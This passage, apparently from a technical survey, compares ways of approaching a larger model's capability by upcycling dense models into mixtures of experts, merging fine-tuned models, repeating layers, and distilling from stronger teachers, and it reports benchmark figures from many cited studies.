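The paper's abstract compares the best upcycled model, which scored 67.6, with a dense model that scored 65.3, but the upcycled model used more compute. At equal compute, an upcycled model led the dense model by 0.9 points. Extra training alone raised the dense model 6.0 points above the starting model, compared with 8.3 points for the best upcycled model.

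In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta (2024) made the experts different before combining them. They trained three copies of Llama 2 7B separately, one on 201 billion tokens of maths, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They then combined the feed-forward blocks of these three models and the original into layers with four experts, and averaged the four models' remaining parameters, including attention. They trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens so that the router could learn which experts to use.

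The result averaged 47.9 over five groups of benchmarks, against 40.7 for the original Llama 2 7B. The dense model reached 44.5 with the same data, and a plainly upcycled model reached 46.3. Much of the advantage over plain upcycling came from training separate small models, which is faster than training one large MoE. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave plain upcycling slightly more computing time than their own method used, it reached 47.3 with less than half as many tokens.

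They also tested Llama 2 13B, a larger member of the same family, which averaged 45.4. Their model therefore recovered 153% of the distance from the 7B model to the 13B model. The group scores show how little such an average can mean:

| Benchmark group | Llama 2 7B | Branch-Train-MiX | Llama 2 13B | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.6 | 27.4 | 16.3 | 244% |
| Code | 16.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 223% |
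| World knowledge | 37.4 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 138% |
| MMLU | 46.1 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 96% |
| Reasoning | 63.3 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 7% |

The large gains are in subjects for which the builders had collected hundreds of billions of tokens. The model's scores barely changed on the reasoning tests, which mostly cover common sense and school science. The recovered share on MMLU is 96% when measured against the 13B model, but about 28% when measured against the family's flagship, Llama 2 70B, which Wei and colleagues list at 68.9. The 28% is approximate because the scores come from different papers.

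Later work casts doubt on whether training experts separately has a lasting benefit. Wei and colleagues trained separate copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Chinese, English and code, using 100 billion tokens for each. The resulting MoE started with a lower loss than one made by plain upcycling, but after 90 billion tokens of joint training the difference was less than 0.01. The separate training used about as much compute as training the MoE on 150 billion tokens.

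*Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024) found that upcycled models scored more than 20% better than models given continued dense training in some settings, but ran up to 40% slower when serving many users.

### Gains over an MoE trained from scratch

An MoE trained from scratch starts far behind an upcycled one but improves faster, because its experts differ from the beginning. In language experiments by Komatsuzaki and colleagues, it caught up after training with about 120% of the compute used to train the original dense model. Komatsuzaki and colleagues concluded that upcycling makes sense when less compute is available than the original training run used, and that starting from scratch may be better when more is available.

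*OLMoE*, which describes a fully open MoE, reports that the advantage of upcycling ran out sooner. The team upcycled OLMo-1B, which had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a model with eight experts. An MoE of the same size trained from scratch overtook it after about 600 billion tokens. If using two experts raises the compute per token by a factor of 1.7, as Wei and colleagues estimate for their own models, training on those 600 billion tokens took about half the compute used to train OLMo-1B. The team trained its own release from scratch, partly because upcycling would have tied it to the dense model's design, which lacked a normalisation step that the team wanted.

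Wei and colleagues trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, upcycled it after 100 billion and 300 billion tokens, and compared the results with MoEs trained from scratch. When the MoE training used two-thirds of the dense model's training compute, the from-scratch MoE roughly matched the one upcycled after 100 billion tokens, and both beat the one upcycled after 300 billion. When it used twice the dense model's compute, the from-scratch MoE beat both upcycled models. They recommend upcycling if the compute budget for MoE training is much smaller than the compute used to train the dense model, and training from scratch if it is at least twice as large. This budget excludes the dense model's own training.

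The rule gives little guidance for budgets in between, and it is based on one very small model. In the shorter test, Wei and colleagues also used a learning rate they considered too low for the model upcycled after 300 billion tokens, so a better-tuned version might have kept its lead for longer.

Drop-Upcycling is meant to keep the head start without the slow progress afterwards. Nakamura and colleagues copy the feed-forward block into each expert as usual. They then pick a random half of the neurons in each expert and replace their weights with random numbers that have the same average and spread. Any two experts still share about a quarter of the original neurons, but a large part of each can develop differently during training.

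The Drop-Upcycling paper tested its method on dense models trained on a trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code, then trained each MoE on another 500 billion. Starting from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Drop-Upcycling averaged 40.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 37.4 for plain upcycling and 34.5 for training from scratch. An MoE that reused only the attention blocks and token tables, with random feed-forward blocks, scored 38.9, so after 500 billion tokens, discarding all the trained feed-forward weights had worked better than copying them.

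Randomising half of each expert brought no benefit in experiments by He and colleagues, but they trained for only 110 billion tokens. Milder randomisation looked promising early in Nakamura and colleagues' runs but fell behind later. Builders with very little compute may therefore do as well with copies that are not randomised.

The largest Drop-Upcycling experiment includes a bigger dense model from the same family, so it resembles an attempt to rebuild a flagship. Training the starting model took 2.70 × 10²² FLOP, which the table does not count for the models built from it.

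| Model | Active / total parameters | Added compute (10²² FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 3.7B, starting model | 3.7B / 3.7B | none | 38.7 |
| Dense 3.7B, trained further | 3.7B / 3.7B | 2.88 | 41.1 |
| MoE from scratch | 5.9B / 18B | 1.98 | 40.1 |
| Drop-Upcycling MoE | 5.9B / 18B | 1.98 | 44.4 |
| Dense 13B, from scratch | 13B / 13B | 7.43 | 44.5 |

The upcycled model closed 98% of the gap to the 13B model, while the dense starting model closed only 41% despite receiving more additional compute. Nakamura and colleagues say the MoE needed about a quarter of the 13B model's compute. That is correct for someone who already has the 3.7B starting model, but including that model's training raises the figure to 63%.

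The 98% figure is probably too high, because the 13B model had not finished training. The paper's learning-rate schedule implies a planned run of 2,072 billion tokens, but the model was scored after 805 billion, when the learning rate was still about 70% of its peak. Models usually improve as the rate falls, and the MoE had completed its schedule. The 3.7B model was also only halfway through its schedule when it was upcycled, so it was not a finished model like those developers release.

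Nakamura and colleagues add that training from scratch never overtook Drop-Upcycling, but their MoE runs used at most about 77% as much compute as training the starting models did. Komatsuzaki and colleagues saw training from scratch overtake upcycling at 120%, and Wei and colleagues found its clearest advantage at 200%. Drop-Upcycling may well delay the crossover, but the Drop-Upcycling runs were too short to show by how much.

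### Upcycled models in use and recent work

*OLMoE* names MiniCPM and Qwen2, besides Mixtral, as released models built this way. Skywork-MoE, released by Wei and colleagues' company Kunlun, is better documented. It was built from the dense Skywork-13B and has 146 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. Its MMLU score rose from 62.7 to 77.4. Its developers do not report how many tokens the upcycled model trained on or how the dense model would have done with the same data, which included a lot of synthetic text. The 14.7-point gain therefore cannot be credited to the experts alone.

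In *Marco-MoE* (2026), Jiang, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba's international commerce division upcycled a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version of Drop-Upcycling and trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens in 29 languages. Their larger model, Marco-Mini, has 17.3 billion parameters, of which 0.86 billion are active. It averaged 63.7 on English benchmarks, about the same as the 63.3 of Qwen3-4B, a dense model from the same family as Qwen3-0.6B. It scored higher than Qwen3-4B on general multilingual tests (50.9 to 48.3) but lower on MMLU (72.8 to 75.2), school maths (76.4 to 81.7) and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (65.1 to 72.3).

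Jiang and colleagues put Marco-Mini's training compute at 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, against 8.64 × 10²³ for Qwen3-4B. Their figure seems to include the training of Qwen3-0.6B, because training on the 5.1 trillion tokens would take only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula. An outsider who repeated the project, starting from the released Qwen3-0.6B, would therefore need around 3% of the compute used to train Qwen3-4B. But part of the result comes from distillation, since a larger Qwen3 model translated and rewrote much of the multilingual training text. Jiang and colleagues did not train the dense 0.6B model on the same data for comparison.

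Upcycling can make a model worse. *DivMoE* (2026) reports that models upcycled with earlier methods fell below their dense starting points after further training on public data. Small experts cut from a single dense model dropped to nearly random accuracy. *DivMoE* instead trains several copies of the model on maths, code, science and common sense, then cuts the experts from those copies. With this method, models of 1 to 4 billion parameters grew to between 3.2 and 12 billion and improved on most of 15 benchmarks. Further training can do harm because recent small models have probably already trained on better data than the public collections that outsiders use.

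Other researchers are still looking for better ways to make experts differ. *SPRI* (2026) starts each expert with a different component of the dense block's weights, while *MASKerade* (2026) freezes the copied weights and learns which connections each expert should use. *Expert Upcycling* (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that is already an MoE, duplicates its experts and extends the router, but keeps the number of experts used per token the same. This approach matched a larger MoE trained from scratch while using about 32% less training compute. The method can therefore also be used on released models that are not dense.

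### Total parameters and flagship capability

In Wei and colleagues' comparison of released models, total size predicted performance poorly. Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, scored 73.0 on MMLU. Skywork-MoE scored 77.4 with less than half as many parameters, and the dense Llama 3 70B scored 78.8 with less than a quarter. Marco-Mini has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and performs about equally well. Data, the length of training and the number of active parameters all affect performance. Of these, copying experts changes only the number of active parameters, and only in some designs.

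Extra experts may help more with remembering facts than with reasoning. In Nakamura and colleagues' largest experiment, the upcycled model closed 134% of the gap to the 13B model on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, but 54% on BBH. Marco-Mini was also further behind Qwen3-4B on BBH than on MMLU, and Branch-Train-MiX improved on knowledge but hardly on reasoning. A plausible explanation is that experts inactive for one token can store facts for others, while the computation per token grows much less. The models' training data differed too much to be sure.

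A flagship's developer has usually spent far more compute on it than on the small models in its family. Llama 2 70B, for example, trained on as many tokens as Llama 2 7B, so it took about ten times the compute. By Wei and colleagues' rule, outsiders with that much compute should train an MoE from scratch. Those with only a fraction of the small model's training compute should upcycle, but the resulting models will mostly be comparable to the next size up in the family. Muse Spark Open could be an easier target, since it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters as Glimmer. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained both on the same number of tokens. If it did, matching the larger model's compute would take 1.4 times Glimmer's training compute, and experimental results conflict on whether starting from the released weights still saves compute at that ratio.

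## Experiments that merge existing models

Merging needs far less compute than adding layers or experts, because it reuses training that others have already done. Outsiders often fine-tune a released model, which means training it a little further on specialised data, and many publish the resulting weights. A builder can combine several of these fine-tuned models with little more than arithmetic, hoping the result will have all their skills.

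### Averages and task vectors

Besides plain averaging, builders can use task arithmetic, which works with the changes that fine-tuning made. The builder subtracts the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version to get its task vector, then adds the task vectors of several versions to the base:

merged weights = base weights + λ × sum of the task vectors

The builder chooses λ, which sets how strongly the changes count. If λ is 1 divided by the number of models, the result is the plain average. Here is an invented example with three weights and two fine-tuned versions of one base:

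| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maths version | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Code version | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The third weight changed only in the code version. Averaging keeps half of that change, while task arithmetic keeps all of it. The second weight rose by 0.4 in the maths version and fell by 0.2 in the code version, so the merged value of 1.2 suits neither version.

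TIES and DARE are meant to reduce this interference. TIES first resets the smallest changes to zero, such as the code version's change of −0.1 to the first weight. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. At the second weight the total is +0.2, so TIES keeps the +0.4 and ignores the −0.2. DARE deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and scales up the rest, for example deleting half and doubling the others. The expected size of the update stays the same, but changes from different models overlap less often.

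### Why the ingredients must be related

All these methods combine weights position by position, so the models need weight tables of the same size. A 70-billion-parameter model has more and larger tables than a 7-billion-parameter one, and most of its weights have no counterpart in the smaller model. A merged model is the same size as each of the models used to make it.

The models also need to share the early part of their training. Two models trained separately from random weights have their neurons in different orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated functions, as averaging neighbouring layers does. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which networks that shared the first part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy. When the networks were trained entirely separately, accuracy could collapse. Some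 researchers reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before merging. Fine-tuned versions of one base model seldom need this, since their neurons start out aligned.

Outsiders could therefore merge fine-tuned versions of Muse Glimmer with each other, but they could not average Glimmer with Muse Spark Open, even though Meta has published the weights of both.

### Merged models against specialists and joint training

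Yadav and colleagues ran one of the largest controlled tests, using Google's PaLM-2 at four sizes. They fine-tuned a specialist for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarising and classifying topics, then merged two to eight specialists at a time. For comparison, they trained a single model on all the tasks together. The table gives results for merging all eight specialists with task arithmetic, starting from a version of PaLM-2 that had already learned to follow instructions. A score of 1 means the merged model performs as well as the relevant specialist on that specialist's own task, or as well as the base model on new tasks.

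| Model size | Own tasks, merged | Own tasks, joint training | New tasks, merged | New tasks, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 8B | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 24B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 64B | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Merged models lost 7 to 14% of the specialists' performance, and joint training always did better on the specialists' own tasks. On new tasks, merging beat joint training only at 64 billion parameters, partly because joint training helped much less at that size than at 24 billion. Merging worked much worse with a weaker base model. When the base had no instruction training, eight merged 64-billion-parameter specialists scored 0.67 on their own tasks, against 0.96 for joint training.

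The losses can be larger. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) reports results on seven language tasks, where the base model averaged 44.5 and the separate specialists 82.0. Task arithmetic was the best of three merging methods at 69.7, recovering 67% of the gap between the base and the specialists. TIES averaged 64.8 and plain averaging 56.1. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, all three merges scored below the base model.

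Outsiders usually have to work with whatever fine-tuned models other people have published. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to 12 of these at a time and compared the result with the best single model in the merge. Merging 12 fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.5 points higher than the best of them. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one fine-tuned version was unusually strong, and no merge beat it. Merging two versions scored 1.8 points lower than the best one, and merging 12 scored 0.6 points lower.

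Some training during the merge can help. *Expert Merging* (2025) describes learning a separate strength for each model's changes in each layer. An extended version that also divides layers into chunks according to their importance did better than joint training in some cases.

### A skill that no ingredient showed

The best evidence that merging can produce something new comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues merged three fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, one trained on Japanese and two on English maths. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tries variations on the best settings so far, chose the settings for combining them with the merging methods TIES and DARE. It scored each merge on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese. The final test used 250 other problems and required both the right number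 and an explanation in Japanese.

The merged model solved 52.0% of the problems, while the best ingredient solved 30.0%. Fine-tuning an ingredient on the same 1,069 problems reached at most 43.2%. Much of the merged model's gain came from the search, since standard settings gave 35.2% with DARE and TIES together and 4.4% with TIES alone. Akiba and colleagues could not compare their model with one trained jointly on the ingredients' data, because that data was not public. The Japanese ingredient descended from a model trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese, and they estimate that this training took over 10,000 GPU-hours. Merging let them reuse that training without access to the data.

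The merged model solved some problems that every ingredient had failed, which Akiba and colleagues call an emergent capability. Part of the gain came from the scoring, which counted answers in English as failures even when the reasoning was correct. They found that the maths ingredient of a similar 13-billion-parameter merge sometimes gave such answers. One of the 7-billion-parameter maths ingredients scores 83.2% on the English test that the Japanese problems were translated from, so the merged model was still worse at maths in Japanese than that ingredient was in English.

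A less obvious gain was that the merged model beat all three source models on two Japanese question-answering tests, JSQuAD and JAQKET. Merging may have improved how it interpreted the questions, or let it express in Japanese information that one source model could express only in English. Either improvement would be useful, but would not require knowledge missing from all three source models.

The maths result also shows how a narrow benchmark can exaggerate progress towards a flagship. The merged 7-billion-parameter model slightly outscored GPT-3.5, which solved 50.4% of the problems, but GPT-4 solved 78.8%. The merged model also far outscored Llama 2 70B, which solved 18.0%, but Llama 2 70B is a general English model, and the search had tuned the merge for this kind of problem.

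### Stacking layers without training

Builders can also make a larger model by stacking layers from two models. SOLAR's developers trained their stacked model further, but some builders don't. The best-known example of a model stacked without further training is Goliath-120B, which OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023) dates to 10 November 2023. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Goliath 120B*, lists its two source models as Xwin and Euryale, both fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. Goliath starts with the first 16 layers of Xwin, followed by layers 8 to 24 of Euryale, then returns to Xwin at layer 17 and keeps alternating. In *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, wolfram credits Goliath as the inspiration for another interleaved model of the same size.

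A model cut up like this can still work because its layers come from sibling models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning changes individual layers in a nearly linear way, so layers from different siblings remain compatible. Goliath also jumps back only about seven layers at each seam, compared with 15 in SOLAR.

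Akiba and colleagues found that stacking layers without further training can fail completely. When they applied a standard stacking recipe to their Mistral models, the result solved none of the 250 maths problems and averaged 16.1 on general Japanese tests, where every source model scored above 56. They got better results when the evolutionary algorithm chose the layers and rescaled the numbers passing between them. Stacking some of the Japanese model's layers onto the 52.0% merge then added three billion parameters and raised its maths score to 55.2%, or eight more problems. This was the best of several pairings they tried, and the general Japanese score fell from 70.5 to 66.2, so the extra parameters brought little clear benefit.

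### Repeating layers of a single model

A builder can also run some of a model's layers twice, which adds depth and compute but no new weights. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, the blogger dnhkng recalls taking first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024 by repeating seven middle layers of a model based on Qwen2-72B. The average score rose by 2.6%. A test of reasoning about long stories contributed most, with a gain of 17.7%, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.3%.

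Repeating a model's layers usually makes it worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain that later layers learned to work on the result of one pass through the middle layers, and a second full pass overshoots that result. They replaced one full step with several smaller ones meant to reach the same end point. With two half-steps through four middle layers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained an average of 0.55 points over 16 tasks. With six layers it lost 0.82 points, and with all 28 it lost 27.7. Their largest headline gain was 2.64 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro.

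An independent test at Microsoft found little benefit at a larger size. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) applied a training-free loop to Qwen3-8B, which increased the compute per token by 25%. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the loop raised the score from 76.0 to 76.6, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This closed 14% of the gap to Qwen3-14B, the next model in the family, which scored 80.2 and took about a third longer to run than the looped model. On GSM8K, the looped model scored 91.4, against 89.4 without the loop and 90.2 for Qwen3-14B, but neither of its leads was statistically significant.

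### How selection inflates the scores

Merges and layer repetitions take so little compute that builders can try hundreds and publish the best. *CircuitProbe* (2026) counts about 110 ways to repeat a block of three to five layers in a 40-layer model. If none of these changes the model's true ability, but chance independently moves each measured score by about one point, the best of the 110 will appear to gain about 2.5 points. Many of the gains reported for merging and repetition are no larger than that.

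In a second experiment, dnhkng searched thousands of layer arrangements of the newer Qwen3.5-27B, using 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about people's emotions. Each test was scored from 0 to 1, and the best arrangement raised the two scores by a combined 0.24. When dnhkng retested 397 leading arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 about emotions, the best combined gain was 0.13, and more than three-quarters of it came from the questions about emotions. The four arrangements that dnhkng released gained at most 0.03 in arithmetic, although one block had gained 0.12 during the search.

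Some of the effect seems to be real. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports the effect of repeating each block of layers in one model. Repeating blocks that crossed layer 6 ruined accuracy, while repeating layers 18 to 22 helped slightly. The model's internal numbers also changed sharply at layer 6. *CircuitProbe* reports that moving a helpful block by one layer removes the gain or makes the model worse. That could mean the block performs a distinct function, but a gain that came from luck would also disappear when the block moved.

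Public leaderboards make the selection problem worse because many builders compete on the same questions. Akiba and colleagues reported that merged models dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard by 2024. They described a project called Automerger, which repeatedly merged random pairs from the top 20 models, and predicted that its output would overfit the leaderboard's tests. A builder can avoid this by choosing a merge on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, as Akiba and colleagues did. The seven-layer repetition was also more credible than most entries because dnhkng had not used the leaderboard's questions to find it.

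### The limit set by the base model

If merging could recover a flagship's capability, adding more ingredients to a small model should bring it steadily closer to a large one. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested how far this goes. They trained nine specialists in maths, science and code at each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made 10,866 merges. The average loss closely followed a simple formula:

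loss = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

Here k is the number of merged specialists and b is a small constant. The floor falls as the base model gets larger, but it does not depend on k. Each task vector has a part that the specialists share on average and a part specific to one specialist. Averaging k vectors keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the rest by k. Near the base model, the loss rises roughly with that variance, which produces the second term. If b is zero, the second specialist removes half of the loss that the first left above the floor, and the tenth removes only about 1% of that amount. In the experiments, six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement that nine gave.

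Increasing model size lowered the loss far more than adding a seventh or eighth specialist. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 at 32 billion. The formula describes equally weighted merges of randomly chosen specialists, so searching carefully for the best specialists and weights could do somewhat better. Benchmark scores were noisier than the loss and levelled off even sooner, at around three specialists.

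Even the improvement over the base originated in the specialists' training. Wang and colleagues trained the specialists on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the merges combined what the specialists had learned. Outsiders could similarly take copies of Muse Glimmer that others had trained in different skills and merge them into one model. If some of those copies had learned from a flagship's outputs, the merged model could inherit part of the flagship's capability, but that part would come from distillation.

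## Experiments that train a student on a stronger model's outputs

Unlike the methods covered so far, distillation can train a student on the flagship's own outputs, so the student can learn things that other fine-tuned models in its family lack. How much it learns depends on what the outputs contain and what the student could already do, and the measured gain also depends on the tests used.

### Three forms of distillation

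The most detailed form matches the teacher's logits. Software converts logits into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At each position in a text, the builder compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and adjusts the student to make it smaller:

logit loss = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

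Suppose only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.67 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about 0.085. It is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Text imitation needs only the words the teacher wrote. The student trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text:

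text loss = −Σ ln q(t), summed over every token t in the teacher's answer

In the example, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, if the teacher wrote the first token, and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if it wrote the third. Over very many answers, both losses lead to the same student, but text imitation needs more samples because each answer is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, which the logits give in full. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives the text-imitation loss for training on chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Builders using this method typically keep only the examples in which the teacher's final answer is correct.

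A student trained on a teacher's texts must later continue from its own text, including mistakes it never saw in training. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the answers and the teacher score them. A builder with access to the teacher's logits can compare the two models' predictions at every token of the student's answer. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models this way after first training them to imitate text, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A builder with access only to the teacher's text can have it grade whole answers, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

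Commercial APIs normally return text, and *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier models increasingly return nothing else. Even where logits are available, models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be matched directly. A flagship and its smaller relative are more likely to share a vocabulary, but this is little help to outsiders who cannot see the flagship's logits. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers also often hide a model's full reasoning or replace it with a short summary.

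### From style to reasoning

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues tested open models trained on the outputs of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. These models picked up the teacher's style and followed instructions better, but they still fell short on facts, coding and problem solving, and paid human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a stronger base model, because imitation did not make up for a weaker one.

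That view changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make R1 reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. These students learned only by imitating the text, without reinforcement learning.

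The table gives their scores. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
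| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

To calculate a recovered share, one also needs the students' scores before distillation. *s1* (2025), which reports another distillation experiment, lists them for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before | After | DeepSeek-R1 | Recovered share |
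|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The points from all three add up to 78%. The shares are approximate because DeepSeek may have started from the version of the model without instruction training.

This result is much better than any that merging or adding layers achieved against a model of R1's class. It seems less surprising given that the student uses 32 billion active parameters per token and R1 uses 37 billion, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters in total. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open are also close in active parameters and far apart in total parameters.

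DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, so a little under half of the distilled student's 46-point gain on AIME was possible without R1. DeepSeek adds that this method takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. However, *DeepDistill* (2025) lists 79.5 on AIME and 65.9 on GPQA for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled student's 72.6 on AIME was therefore not the limit for a model of its size.

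The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they first appear to. R1's outputs include the working as well as the answer, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84% of MATH-500 without training on them. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that the base model matters most, and DeepSeek's results don't contradict this. The 1.5-billion-parameter student also learned from R1 but scored only 28.9 on AIME.

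### How many examples a student needs

A large student may need very few examples. *s1* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from the API of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The student's score rose from 26.7 to 56.7 on AIME 2024 and from 49.0 to 59.6 on GPQA. *s1* used one eight-hundredth as many samples as DeepSeek and achieved about two-thirds of DeepSeek's gain on AIME and four-fifths of its gain on GPQA.

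Small students seem to need far more examples. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 15.0 on AIME 2024 before distillation. An early version trained on 17,000 examples scored 14.3. The score rose to 29.3 with 114,000 examples, 60.7 with a million, and 69.0 with the final set of 1.2 million. The training recipe also improved between versions, so the number of examples does not explain the whole rise. Plausibly, the 32-billion-parameter model already had most of the skill and only needed to be shown how to work through a problem at length, whereas the smaller one had to learn more of it.

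Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find which training data work best, most with 31,600 examples. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times was a good way to get more data. One or two good sources of questions worked better than a mixture of 16. Filtering out wrong answers hardly helped, so outsiders lose little by skipping the work of checking answers.

### Choosing a teacher

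A stronger model can be a worse teacher than a weaker one. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But when Guha and colleagues trained students using maths questions, QwQ-32B's students averaged 44.2 and R1's averaged 41.6. With programming questions, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. R1's students still scored higher in some cases, such as on science after training with programming questions. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only about 30.

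A student model may learn less from a teacher that is too far ahead of it, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. If the effect were strong, a withheld flagship would be a poor teacher for the smaller models in its family. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that earlier studies had compared distilled students with each other but not with the same students before distillation. They added that comparison for Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on solutions to questions from the MATH training set. In most cases distillation had made the students worse at maths, so the earlier studies had largely been comparing how much it harmed each student.

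They then chose 15 BBH tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. Distillation usually helped on these tasks. Where it did, a 14-billion-parameter teacher often suited the smallest students better than a 72-billion-parameter one, and 8 of 11 tasks showed signs of a capacity gap. Only 2 of 10 tasks showed such signs when a teacher that wrote short reasoning was compared with one that wrote long reasoning. When the two teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one's students were better or about as good, mainly because it solved more questions and so supplied more training examples. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough.

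The practical lesson for outsiders is to test the student before training it. The choice of teacher is secondary, and a freely downloadable teacher may work as well as the flagship if the aim is a high score.

### Teachers behind a commercial API

Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned a very small student model, Llama 3.2 3B, on outputs from three current commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the student solved 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on step-by-step solutions from the commercial models. On the harder MATH problems, it went from 1.0% to 11.3% with questions and answers alone, and to between 12% and 16% with the step-by-step solutions. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from full traces, though still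 a useful amount, and it generally learned least from bare answers.

The untrained model scored only 0.8%, probably because it failed to produce answers in a usable form, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The commercial teachers also had no visible advantage over a downloadable 7-billion-parameter model, itself one of R1's students. In the same study, solutions from that model took the 3-billion-parameter student to about 57% on GSM8K, so the quality of the teacher was evidently not what limited this student.

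On-policy distillation can use a teacher's API to grade the student's own answers as well as to collect the teacher's. In Hong and colleagues' method, the student writes eight answers to each problem and the teacher writes four. The teacher compares the two sets and writes 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a key step is correct. It then marks each student answer against these criteria, and the weighted share that the answer meets is its reward in reinforcement learning.

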